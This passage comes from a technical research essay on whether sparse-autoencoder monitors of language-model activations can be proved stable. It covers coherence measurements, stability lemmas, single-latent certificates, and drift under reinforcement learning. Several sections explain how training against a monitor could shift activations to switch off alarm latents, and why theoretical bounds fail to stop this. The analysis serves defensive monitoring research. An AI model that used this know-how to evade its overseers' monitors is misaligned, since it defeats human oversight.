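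The lemma of Sulam and colleagues allows the code to change by up to $1/\sqrt{1 - \eta_s}$ times the change in the activation. With a coherence of 0.9995, that factor is at least $1/\sqrt{0.0005}$, or about 45. In a toy example, moving one unit of weight from an atom to its near-twin changes the code by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ but the activation by only $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0005} \approx 0.032$.

The guarantee can still hold for some activations when a dictionary contains one pair of twins. The proof uses RIP only for the $s$ atoms closest to becoming active, so a designer could replace $\eta_s$ with a number computed for those atoms alone. Twins that are both far from becoming active would not affect that number.

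If one twin is active, however, the other is always either active or close to switching on. In the Lasso code, the active twin's inner product with the unexplained part $r$ is exactly $\lambda$ in absolute value, and the other twin's differs from it by at most $0.032\,\|r\|$. Near such an activation, the designer must accept either a certified radius below 2% of $\|r\|$ or a factor of 45.

The classifier determines whether this instability affects the alarm. If both twins have the same weight, moving activity from one to the other leaves the score unchanged. A monitor that reads only one of them could fail to raise the alarm after such a move.

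### Coherence in trained SAEs

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms for 4,096-entry activations, and on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a small research model, with 4,096 atoms for 512-entry activations. They compared TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE.

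| Model and target number of active latents | Design | Maximum coherence | 90th percentile of coherence | Explained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 32 | TopK | 0.989 | 0.329 | 0.760 | 13.9% |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | Elastic net | 0.963 | 0.628 | 0.719 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.505 | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Elastic net | 0.585 | 0.143 | 0.199 | 55.4% |
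| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | TopK | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.580 | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | Elastic net | 0.862 | 0.182 | 0.400 | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.656 | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | Elastic net | 0.989 | 0.218 | 0.469 | 39.3% |

The percentile describes each atom's overlap with its nearest neighbour. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. A dead latent is one that stayed at zero throughout a long window of training.

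The TopK dictionaries on Llama contain at least one pair of atoms whose coherence rounds to 1.000. That coherence is at least 0.9995, so the factor of 45 is a lower limit. On Pythia, a coherence of 0.989 gives a factor of at least 9.5. Most atoms are much better separated. In the Llama SAE with 32 active latents, nine atoms in ten have no neighbour closer than 0.313.

These SAEs are probably worse than the ones developers would deploy. The Llama SAEs trained for 100,000 steps on about 400 million tokens, and Chaudhry and colleagues left out the usual methods for reviving dead latents to compare the designs without them. They attribute the high coherence to a small group of redundant active latents, but their figures also include dead latents. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which analyzes 40 released decoders, notes that a dead latent still has a direction and still affects measurements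 of the dictionary, but doesn't change what the model computes.

Released SAEs show a milder version of the same pattern. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents were much more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but only a small fraction had a near-duplicate. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and the live latents among these were not typical of the rest. A similarity of 0.97 already gives a factor of 5.8.

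Some pairs of atoms with high coherence are harmless. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents whose encoder vectors and atoms both point in nearly opposite directions. The atoms in such a pair have coherence close to 1 because the definition uses absolute values. But when latents can't be negative, as in an SAE, an inactive atom becomes active only when its inner product with the unexplained part rises to $+\lambda$. If one atom of an opposite pair is active, the other's inner product is about $-\lambda$, so it is about $2\lambda$ from switching on and the certificate can leave it out.

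### A report that the conditions hold

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, report a more favourable result, that their SAE meets both conditions of their theorem. Under the theorem, the SAE recovers the true dictionary if the coherence $\mu$ is below 1 and the number of active features $k$ is below $c/\mu$, for some constant $c$. They trained the SAE, which has 2,048 latents, on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using one activation per sentence of the model's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems.

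The test is weak because every dictionary without an exact duplicate has a coherence below 1, and the second condition means little until $c$ has a value. The proof requires $(2k - 1)\mu$ to be below 1, which sets $c$. With a coherence of 0.1, that allows at most five active features. The proof also assumes every active feature has the minimum strength, although a strong feature interferes more than a weak one.

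Zhang and colleagues also measured the learned dictionary, since nobody can observe the true one, and justified the substitution by the learned dictionary's low reconstruction error. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the atoms are right. In the experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, SAEs learned atoms pointing in the wrong directions. The favourable report doesn't conflict with the measurements on Llama, because it concerns a much smaller dictionary for a narrower kind of text, and its conditions are looser than those a stability certificate needs.

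Other theories assume good separation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes low coherence in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sparse sums of concept directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes the lower half of RIP, the half that stability needs: for some $\gamma$, the dictionary maps every code with $2k$ active latents to a vector at least $\gamma$ times as long as the code. A coherence of 0.9995 would force $\gamma$ below 0.023. That doesn't refute these theories, because a model's own features could be well separated even if the SAE's atoms are not, but a monitor has to work with the SAE's atoms.

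### The best possible dictionary

Better training might spread the atoms out, but there is a limit to how far apart they can be. Take $m$ atoms of length one in $n$ dimensions and average the squared inner product over all $m^2$ ordered pairs, including each atom with itself. This average is at least $1/n$. It is the simplest of the Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives for feature dictionaries. Leaving out the $m$ pairs that match an atom with itself gives

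$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}.$$

For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence $\mu$ is at least 0.0154. A guarantee based on coherence requires $(s-1)\mu$ to be below 1 for $s$ atoms, so it covers at most about 66. At 66 atoms, the code could still move more than 50 times as far as the activation, so the guarantee is almost empty. Limiting the code's movement to at most twice the activation's reduces the number to 49. Coherence can guarantee Candès's condition for recovering a true code, $\eta_{2k} < 0.414$, for at most 13 active latents.

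A dictionary would have to meet the Welch bound exactly to reach even these numbers. In a random dictionary of the same size, the largest of the 8.6 billion pairwise overlaps is about 0.10, so the theorem's guarantee covers only about ten active atoms. The SAEs on Llama had between 32 and 128 active latents.

A guarantee based on RIP can cover more active latents than one based on coherence, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that we have to check RIP before applying the guarantee to a trained network. Proving that a dictionary satisfies RIP is generally intractable, although a single pair of nearly identical latents is enough to prove that it doesn't.

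In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tried another way to certify trained SAEs. In his design, each atom has non-zero values at only a few fixed coordinates. His theorem guarantees that every sparse code is unique if the atoms in any small set mostly have their non-zero values at different coordinates and each atom spreads its weight evenly. He estimated this overlap and evenness for SAEs on Pythia 70M, and the certificate failed for all of them.

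Some of these failures occur because there are too few coordinates for the atoms to avoid overlapping. With 64 active latents, the theorem concerns sets of 128 atoms. If each atom uses 50 coordinates, the set uses coordinates 6,400 times in total. Only 512 coordinates exist, so at least 92% of those uses are repeats. The theorem requires that share to be below half. Mendoza-Smith chose the number of active latents for good reconstruction, as SAE designers generally do, and his SAEs still reconstructed activations well. A failed certificate doesn't prove that the codes are unstable, but it leaves a monitor without a guarantee that they are stable.

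### A more stable design and its price

The elastic net design of Chaudhry and colleagues handles twin atoms by changing the training loss. Suppose two atoms are identical and an activation needs a total weight of 2 on them. The codes $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, so a tiny change in the activation can switch the solution from one to another. Adding a penalty on the squared latents makes $(1, 1)$ the best code, because its squares sum to 2 while those of the other two codes sum to 4. Small changes in the activation then no longer cause a jump.

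This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the dictionary at all. Let $\lambda_2$ be the weight of the squared penalty, $v$ the change in the activation and $\Delta$ the resulting change in the optimal code. Comparing the optimality conditions before and after the change gives

$$\|D\Delta\|_2^2 + 2\lambda_2\|\Delta\|_2^2 \le \|v\|_2\,\|D\Delta\|_2.$$

Whatever the value of $\|D\Delta\|_2$, the difference $\|v\|_2\|D\Delta\|_2 - \|D\Delta\|_2^2$ is at most $\|v\|_2^2/4$. It follows that

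$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \frac{\|v\|_2}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}.$$

The theorem holds even for a dictionary full of duplicates, but the constant is large. Chaudhry and colleagues used $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, which lets the code move by up to 35 times the change in the activation, hardly better than the factor of 45 for a pair of twins. They scaled the Llama activations to a length of 64, so a change of 1% could move the optimal code by up to 23. Reducing the factor to 2 would require a $\lambda_2$ of about 0.03, some 300 times larger, and they warn that too large a value makes the codes dense and hard to interpret.

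The measured dictionaries improved more than the theorem requires. At about 32 active latents on Llama, maximum coherence fell from 1.000 to 0.585, which lowers the minimum factor from 45 to 1.6. But explained variance also fell, from 0.505 to 0.199. The reconstruction therefore misses about four fifths of the variance, and a monitor that reads latents has no direct access to that part.

The improvement also shrinks as more latents become active, and with 128 active, maximum coherence is back at 0.989. On Pythia, the new design lowered maximum coherence slightly but nearly doubled the 90th percentile, so its atoms overlapped more overall. Even the best result, 0.585, exceeds Candès's limit of 0.414 for a single active latent. The coherence bound also covers only two atoms.

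A second part of the design could hurt safety monitors in particular. The L1 penalty on each latent depends on a running average of its activity. A latent whose average is a hundredth of the reference level gets ten times the standard penalty, the maximum allowed. This suppresses spurious latents, but it would equally penalise a latent for a dangerous behaviour that rarely appears in the training text.

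Low explained variance also weakens the classical recovery theorem, whose bound grows with the error in the activation. Suppose the dictionary were good enough for the constant of 8.82 that Candès, Romberg and Tao give, and count the unexplained part of the activation as the error. The TopK SAE with 32 active latents on Llama explains 50.5% of the variance, so the error's typical length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.70$ times that of the activation, measured from the average activation. The theorem then guarantees only that the recovered code is within about 6.2 activation lengths of the true one. Codes in a good dictionary are about as long as the activations they represent, so this bound barely constrains the recovered code. On Pythia with 128 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the bound is still 2.7 activation lengths. The lemma of Sulam and colleagues avoids this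 problem because it doesn't assume a true code.

### The encoder does not solve the Lasso

Even with a perfect dictionary, the lemma would not describe an SAE exactly, because it concerns the Lasso code and an SAE computes its code in a single encoder pass. The resulting loss in quality is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity can't eliminate this gap if it has to handle all codes with up to $K \ge 2$ active latents, even when the dictionary satisfies RIP and exact recovery is possible.

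Three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart so that $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, are enough to show the obstacle. Every activation in the plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active latents. Suppose a ReLU encoder computed the first latent correctly from a score $w \cdot x + b$.

1. For activations built from $d_1$ and $d_2$, the score must equal the weight on $d_1$ whatever the weight on $d_2$. That requires $w \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot d_2 = 0$.
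2. For activations built from $d_1$ and $d_3$, the same reasoning requires $w \cdot d_3 = 0$.
3. But $d_3 = -d_1 - d_2$, so $w \cdot d_3$ must be $-1$.

No encoder of this form can meet both requirements, however long it is trained, but a solver can because it can treat the two cases differently.

The gap is large in practice. Mendoza-Smith replaced the trained encoders of his SAEs with orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses one atom at a time, refitting the weights after each choice and using the remaining error to choose the next. This reduced reconstruction error by 15% to 25%. For an ordinary SAE on Pythia 70M with 64 active latents, relative error fell from 0.365 to 0.279, but speed on the same GPU dropped from about 2.2 million tokens per second to 207. A company could hardly monitor all its traffic at that speed, though it might re-examine a small sample this way.

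Choosing atoms one at a time also helps with twins, because after the algorithm has used one, little remains for the other to explain. A TopK encoder scores all the latents at once and may select both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) built matching pursuit into an SAE and trained it on language-model activations. That SAE's full dictionary had more overlap than those of standard SAEs, but the atoms it used together overlapped less. Maximum coherence can therefore rank two SAEs wrongly when the encoder rarely combines overlapping atoms.

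None of this makes the ordinary encoder unstable. Its single pass through ReLU can be more stable than the Lasso, as Muthukumar and Sulam showed with their certificates. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this stability is part of the problem. When atoms nearly coincide, they say, the optimal code changes too abruptly for a simple encoder to follow, and the affected latents die during training. The encoder is then stable but misses features. A designer who wants the Lasso guarantee has to run a Lasso solver in the monitor. Matching pursuit is not enough, since the lemma doesn't cover it.

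### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Some researchers avoid worst-case conditions by asking only that a dictionary work for typical inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes RIP to a condition called aRIP, which applies to the latents active on either input in a sampled pair, so researchers can estimate it from data. If aRIP holds, reconstruction error is low and some mild further assumptions are met, two training runs recover nearly the same codes, apart from the order of the latents. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that their training algorithm recovers every feature when the data come from a particular statistical model.

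These results are useful for interpreting a model on ordinary text, but they all assume that the model's activations resemble those in the sample. Training against the monitor breaks this assumption because it changes which activations occur. Two atoms that almost never fire together in the sample add little to an estimate of aRIP, even if a model could use the overlap between them to avoid triggering the monitor.

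Under Vompa's bound, 4,018 dimensions were enough in the earlier example to read 32 active features from a random dictionary of 32,768 atoms, with a 1% probability of failure. That probability applies to one combination of features chosen before the dictionary is drawn. There are about $10^{109}$ ways to choose 32 atoms from 32,768, so a 1% failure rate would still leave about $10^{107}$ combinations for which the reading fails. An optimiser has to find only one of them that the model can produce while carrying out the unwanted behaviour.

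The same formula covers every combination of features if we divide the 1% failure probability among them. We also have to cover the $2^{32}$ possible patterns of signs for each combination, but only with every feature at full strength, since the worst error always occurs there. The failure probability allowed for each case is then about $10^{-121}$, which raises the requirement to about 74,000 dimensions, eighteen times as many as an activation of Llama 3.1 8B has. The number of dimensions needed for a worst-case guarantee grows as $k^2$ because covering all combinations multiplies a requirement proportional to $k$ by a logarithm that grows roughly with $k$.

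Vompa's simulations, with up to 40,000 trials per setting, support the typical-case formula, but they draw the atoms and the active features at random. Trained dictionaries differ in both respects. Related features, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions and tend to occur together. The overlap in direction can help a decoder when it adds to the right signal, but it gives no protection once training against the monitor favours the unusual combinations in which it cancels that signal.

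### A certificate for a single latent

There is a guarantee that needs neither RIP nor a Lasso solver, and it covers the encoder that an SAE actually uses. Take a JumpReLU latent with encoder row $w$, bias $b$ and threshold $\theta$. It is on when $w \cdot x + b > \theta$. If the activation changes by $v$, the left-hand side changes by $w \cdot v$, which can't be lower than $-\|w\|_2\|v\|_2$. The latent therefore stays on as long as

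$$\|v\|_2 < \frac{w \cdot x + b - \theta}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the latent's margin above its threshold. The certificate is exact because a change of this length in the direction of $-w$ brings the latent down to the threshold. If the monitor's alarm threshold is higher than $\theta$, that threshold replaces $\theta$ in the formula.

In the toy SAE, the "passwords" latent has the encoder row $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a bias of $-1$. If we give it a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the latent is on only when its value exceeds 1. For the activation $(3, 0.5)$ its value is $1.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 1.2$, so the margin is 0.2. Because the encoder row has length 1, the latent stays on for every change to the activation shorter than 0.2. Subtracting $0.2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ gives the activation $(2.88, 0.34)$, where the value is exactly 1 and the latent switches off.

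Comparing latents requires dividing each margin by the length of the latent's row. Doubling the row, the bias and the threshold would double the margin to 0.4 without making the latent any harder to switch off. A latent with a margin of 10 and a row of length 20 is easier to switch off than one with a margin of 1 and a row of length 1.

TopK needs a different version, since another latent can displace a selected one. Let $z_i$ be the value of a selected latent before the selection and $z_j$ that of an unselected one. $z_i$ stays larger than $z_j$ for every change shorter than $(z_i - z_j)/\|w_i - w_j\|_2$. Latent $i$ therefore stays selected within a radius equal to the smallest of these distances over all unselected latents. With $k = 1$ in the toy SAE, the value of "invoices" exceeds that of "passwords" by 0.8 and their encoder rows are 0.89 apart, so the radius is about 0.89. Twins are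 less of a problem here, because a small change raises or lowers both of their values almost equally.

When a classifier reads several latents, its score is a linear function of the activation as long as none of those latents switches on or off. The weight vector of this function is the sum of the latents' encoder rows, each multiplied by the classifier's weight for that latent. The earlier toy classifier, with weights $(-0.5, 0, 2)$, has the combined vector $-0.5\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 1.6)$, of length 1.75. A change of 0.23 in the activation could therefore lower its score from 0.4 to an alarm threshold of 0. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1 on every latent, however, a change of only 0.2 can switch off the "passwords" latent and stop the alarm, so the certified radius is 0.2.

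The same calculation works for a plain probe, whose radius is its margin divided by the length of its weight vector. A monitor on one latent is itself a linear probe whose direction comes from the SAE's encoder, so the certificate gives no reason to expect an SAE monitor to be harder to evade than a probe on raw activations. A designer can still use the certificate to compare the two, by computing both monitors' radii for each harmful example that triggers the alarm and then comparing the radius that, say, 90% of the examples exceed for each monitor.

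## Whether a bound on small changes constrains training

Trained dictionaries do not meet the conditions of the stability theorems, but better training methods might one day produce one that meets them all. The theorems would then give a minimum distance that an activation must move before the monitor stops flagging it. The protection this offers depends on how far training moves activations and on what the model can still do after the move.

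### How far an activation must move

Suppose every activation is an exact sparse combination of atoms, $x = Dz$, with no unexplained part. The monitor reads one latent, which has strength $a$. To silence it, the model must produce another activation $x' = Dz'$ in which that latent is zero. The two codes then differ by at least $a$ in that one coordinate. Their difference can be non-zero only on the joint support, meaning the latents that are active in at least one of the two codes. If $\eta$ is the RIP constant for codes of that size, then

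$$\|x - x'\|_2 = \|D(z - z')\|_2 \ge \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\|z - z'\|_2 \ge \sqrt{1-\eta}\;a.$$

With 32 active latents in each code, the dictionary has to satisfy RIP at order 64.

A move of length $a$ can always silence the latent, because subtracting $a$ times its atom removes it and leaves the other latents unchanged. For $a = 5$ and $\eta = 0.19$, the shortest silencing move is therefore between 4.5 and 5. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, raises the lower limit to $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,a$, or 4.91. If the alarm threshold is 1 instead of 0, the latent has to fall by only 4, and the range from 4.5 to 5 becomes 3.6 to 4.

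In the toy dictionary, a move can be shorter than $a$. A "passwords" latent of strength 5 alone gives the activation $(3, 4)$. Deleting it moves the activation to $(0, 0)$, a distance of 5. Replacing it with 4 units of "recipes" moves the activation to $(0, 4)$, a distance of only 3, because the two atoms overlap by 0.8. "Invoices" and "recipes" together can reproduce "passwords" exactly, so replacing it with both can leave the activation unchanged. A dictionary with a small $\eta$ for the joint support rules out such short exchanges.

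Even in a good dictionary, removing a latent requires a modest change to the activation. If the atoms are nearly at right angles, an activation with 32 latents, each of strength 5, has a length of about 28. Removing one latent changes the activation by 18% of its length and turns it by about 10 degrees.

The part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained weakens the result further. If this part has length at most $\epsilon$ before and after the move, the minimum distance falls to $\sqrt{1-\eta}\,a - 2\epsilon$. In the example, this reaches zero when $\epsilon$ is 2.25, or 8% of the activation's length. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance typically leaves an unexplained part about 32% as long as the activation, so RIP gives no minimum distance for such an SAE. The certificate for a single latent still applies, since it uses only the encoder row and the latent's margin.

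### Why a minimum distance is not a barrier

Sulam and colleagues' certificate applies to an attacker who can change an input by at most a fixed amount $\nu$, but training has no such limit. A small learning rate restricts each update, but not the sum of thousands of updates. Suppose each update moves an activation by 0.01. If every step points the same way, the activation moves a distance of 5 in 500 updates. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so moving a distance of 5 takes about 250,000. Unlike ordinary training, training on an objective that includes the monitor favours updates in the direction that turns off a particular latent.

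A larger minimum distance may still help. Training would probably need more updates to cover it, so there would be more chances for developers to notice the change or for the change to disrupt something the reward depends on.

The theorem also leaves out the rest of the model. Suppose a later layer produces the behaviour when the inner product of the activation with some vector $r$ is large. Removing a latent of strength $a$ with atom $d$ lowers that product by $a\langle r, d\rangle$. If $r$ and $d$ are unit vectors, the product falls by $a$ when they point the same way, which may stop the behaviour, and stays the same when they are at right angles. RIP describes only the dictionary, which doesn't include $r$. Training can also change $r$, so a change to the activation that would have disabled the behaviour in the original model may leave it intact in the trained one.

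An experiment on arithmetic shows that a latent and a behaviour can be only loosely linked. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of latents that seemed to support arithmetic in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing these latents from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

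The arithmetic latents also fired on logical deduction problems, but removing them there made almost no difference. Forcing them to be active in the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. Silencing these latents to evade a monitor would therefore hurt the model's performance on arithmetic but barely affect it on logical deduction. Similar removal tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

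### Whether a divergence penalty supplies the missing limit

Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for departing from the original. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is that probability for the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

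The penalty can discourage misbehaviour itself. If the original model cheats on 1% of its attempts at a task, a model that always cheats has a divergence of at least $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, on that task. But the penalty depends only on the text, so it is the same for open and hidden cheating that produce the same answers. It therefore does nothing to preserve the internal state that triggers the alarm.

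Theory confirms that similar outputs need not mean similar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that score each possible next token by the inner product of a final representation $f(x)$ with a vector $g(y)$ for that token. Standard language models have this form. Suppose two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their representations and token vectors span the whole space. Then an invertible matrix $A$ connects the representations:

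$$f(x) = A\,f'(x).$$

The token vectors change in the opposite way and cancel the effect of $A$ on the scores. The whole final representation can therefore rotate or stretch while the KL divergence remains exactly zero, but a dictionary fitted to the old representation does not change with it.

When the divergence is small but not zero, even this linear relationship can fail. The proof starts with a model whose token vectors all have the same length. It constructs a second model by shuffling these vectors among the tokens, then moving each input's representation so that it keeps its angle to the vector of its most likely token. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map connects the two sets of representations. As the token vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same token for each input, and the divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The representations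 stay as far from a linear relationship as before. The models still rank very unlikely tokens differently, but those differences barely affect the divergence.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows that a limit on the divergence does constrain representations if no token's probability falls below some floor $\tau$. The argument goes through the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $d_{\text{logit}}$ is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors of centred logits, then

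$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

The constant is too large for the bound to be useful. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a probability floor of one in a million and a divergence of 0.01, the bound permits a typical difference of about 12 per logit. The floor alone keeps that difference below 14.

The same paper tested this on image classifiers by training student networks to match a teacher's outputs. On pictures of birds, students trained with the KL divergence named the class at least as accurately as the teacher. But linear classifiers fitted to their representations recovered attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, accuracy on those attributes was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

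A language model trained with reinforcement learning probably stays closer to the original model than these students did to their teacher, because it starts as an exact copy and changes gradually. But the theorems concern only the final representation, and a monitor may read a much earlier layer, which the outputs constrain even less directly.

A penalty on changes to the activations themselves would constrain training. Suppose it keeps the mean squared distance from the original activations at 1 or below. By Markov's inequality, at most $1/4.5^2$, or about 5%, of activations can then have moved by 4.5 or more. In the earlier example, the monitored latent would stay active in the other 95%. However, a rare behaviour could fall entirely within the 5%, and the penalty would also restrict what the model can legitimately learn.

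### When the model moves and the dictionary does not

Sulam and colleagues have a lemma that looks relevant here, because it compares the codes that two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ give to the same input. They use it to extend their results from a training sample to new data. Let $\epsilon$ be the most by which the matrix $D - D'$ can stretch a vector of length one. For inputs of length at most one, and with no attacker,

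$$\|\varphi_D(x) - \varphi_{D'}(x)\|_2 \le \frac{3\sqrt{s}}{2\lambda(1-\eta_s)}\,\epsilon,$$

provided that the encoder gap is at least $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(5/\sqrt{\lambda} + 2/\lambda + 2)$.

The condition on the gap is very strict. No gap can exceed $\lambda$, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the expression in brackets is about 23, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0001. Turning a single atom by a hundredth of a degree is enough to break the condition.

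The lemma also describes a dictionary that moves while the activations stay fixed, whereas in training the activations move and the dictionary stays fixed. The two situations are equivalent if the model's activations all rotate together, because reading rotated activations with the old dictionary gives the same codes as reading the old activations with a dictionary rotated the opposite way. Even then, the lemma covers only very small rotations.

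The ordinary stability lemma allows far larger changes to the model than the lemma on changed dictionaries, because it treats them as changes to the activation. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the largest possible gap, it allows an activation of length one to change by up to 0.1, which corresponds to a rotation of nearly 6 degrees. The lemma on changed dictionaries therefore adds nothing for a monitor whose model has changed.

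### How much ordinary training moves activations

Theory sets no useful limit on how far training moves a model, so the distance has to be measured. Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with 600 steps of reinforcement learning, saving 13 checkpoints. They trained one TopK SAE, with 12,288 latents and 32 active at a time, on activations from all the checkpoints. They then used this fixed SAE to encode each checkpoint's activations, so that each latent represented the same direction throughout.

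At layer 27, near the output, the overlap between the latents active in the original model and those active in the trained one fell steadily from 100% to 71.6%. The overlap is the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either model. If 32 latents are active in each model, an overlap of 71.6% means that they share about 27. The unexplained share of the variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%.

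The change was concentrated in a few latents, mostly ones for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. About 86% of the total increase in latent activity occurred in the first 50 training steps. The largest change in any latent's average activity was more than four times as big at layer 27 as at layer 6, which suggests that monitors on earlier layers need less maintenance. Which latents changed also depended on the training method. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the changes had an average rank correlation of only 0.42.

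Because this SAE had already seen activations from every checkpoint, it probably described the trained model better than a dictionary fixed before training would have. Wilhelm and colleagues gave their reward-hacking monitor a similar advantage. They trained its SAEs, with 8,000 latents at each of the last four layers, on activations from the versions with 0% and 100% reward-hacking data. These are the monitor's F1 scores for each training mixture when the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning:

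| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (used to fit the monitor) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (used to fit the monitor) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

If drift were the main source of error, the scores should be lowest for the four mixtures that the monitor had never seen. Llama's lowest score is for one of these, the 5% mixture, but Qwen's is for the 100% mixture. This is probably because the classifier learned to recognise which version of the model had produced an activation, while the F1 score compares its decisions with GPT-4o's label for each answer. The two can differ because a model trained only on reward hacking can still answer some questions honestly.

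Research on plain probes offers a better test of a monitor fixed in advance. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes on the updated models. Each probe was trained to detect harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations, or prompts that a model should refuse. There were 2,520 tests, one for each combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

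Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the weights, did so in 43%. The AUC ended below 0.70 in about 14% of the fine-tuning tests. The probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of their tests across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Fine-tuning a model to remove personal data from text did the most damage to the personal-data probes.

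Duan did not use SAEs, but the results are relevant because a monitor on one latent is a linear probe. They may understate the problem for a deployed monitor, because the AUC depends only on how examples rank. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold could stop firing.

None of these updates included the monitor in its objective, so they give a baseline for how much drift to expect when nothing pushes the model towards the monitor's blind spots.

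### What refitting can restore

Refitting means retraining the dictionary or the classifier on the changed model's activations. It works if the model still represents the difference between good and bad behaviour but now does so in a different way. Duan found that newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had usually shifted the signal without erasing it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless completions remained separable even after a fixed probe had stopped flagging the harmful ones.

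Some repairs need few labels or none. If all scores have shifted together, the operator can reset the threshold using text known to be harmless. Realignment maps the new activations back towards the old ones and needs only unlabelled text. In 216 tests, Duan found 111 probes that needed repair, and realignment without labels repaired all of them.

The required map may be more than a rotation. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the activations corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting all of it also required stretching them along about 16 to 64 directions.

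Another approach, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, usually 300, instead of by the model's own coordinates. If the model changes, the operator reruns the same examples, without labels. Rotating all the activations leaves these angles unchanged, so the old probe still works.

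These probes lost less performance after model updates than standard ones. When Bakker and Louizos moved them to a different model, they kept at least 85% of their AUC above chance on average, so a probe with an AUC of 0.90 would typically score about 0.84 after the move. But transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could detect the property well. The tests also used raw activations rather than latents.

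Refitting the dictionary itself also requires no labels, but Du and colleagues point out that separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 in the new dictionary has no connection to latent 500 in the old one. Someone has to interpret the new latents and retrain the classifier that uses them.

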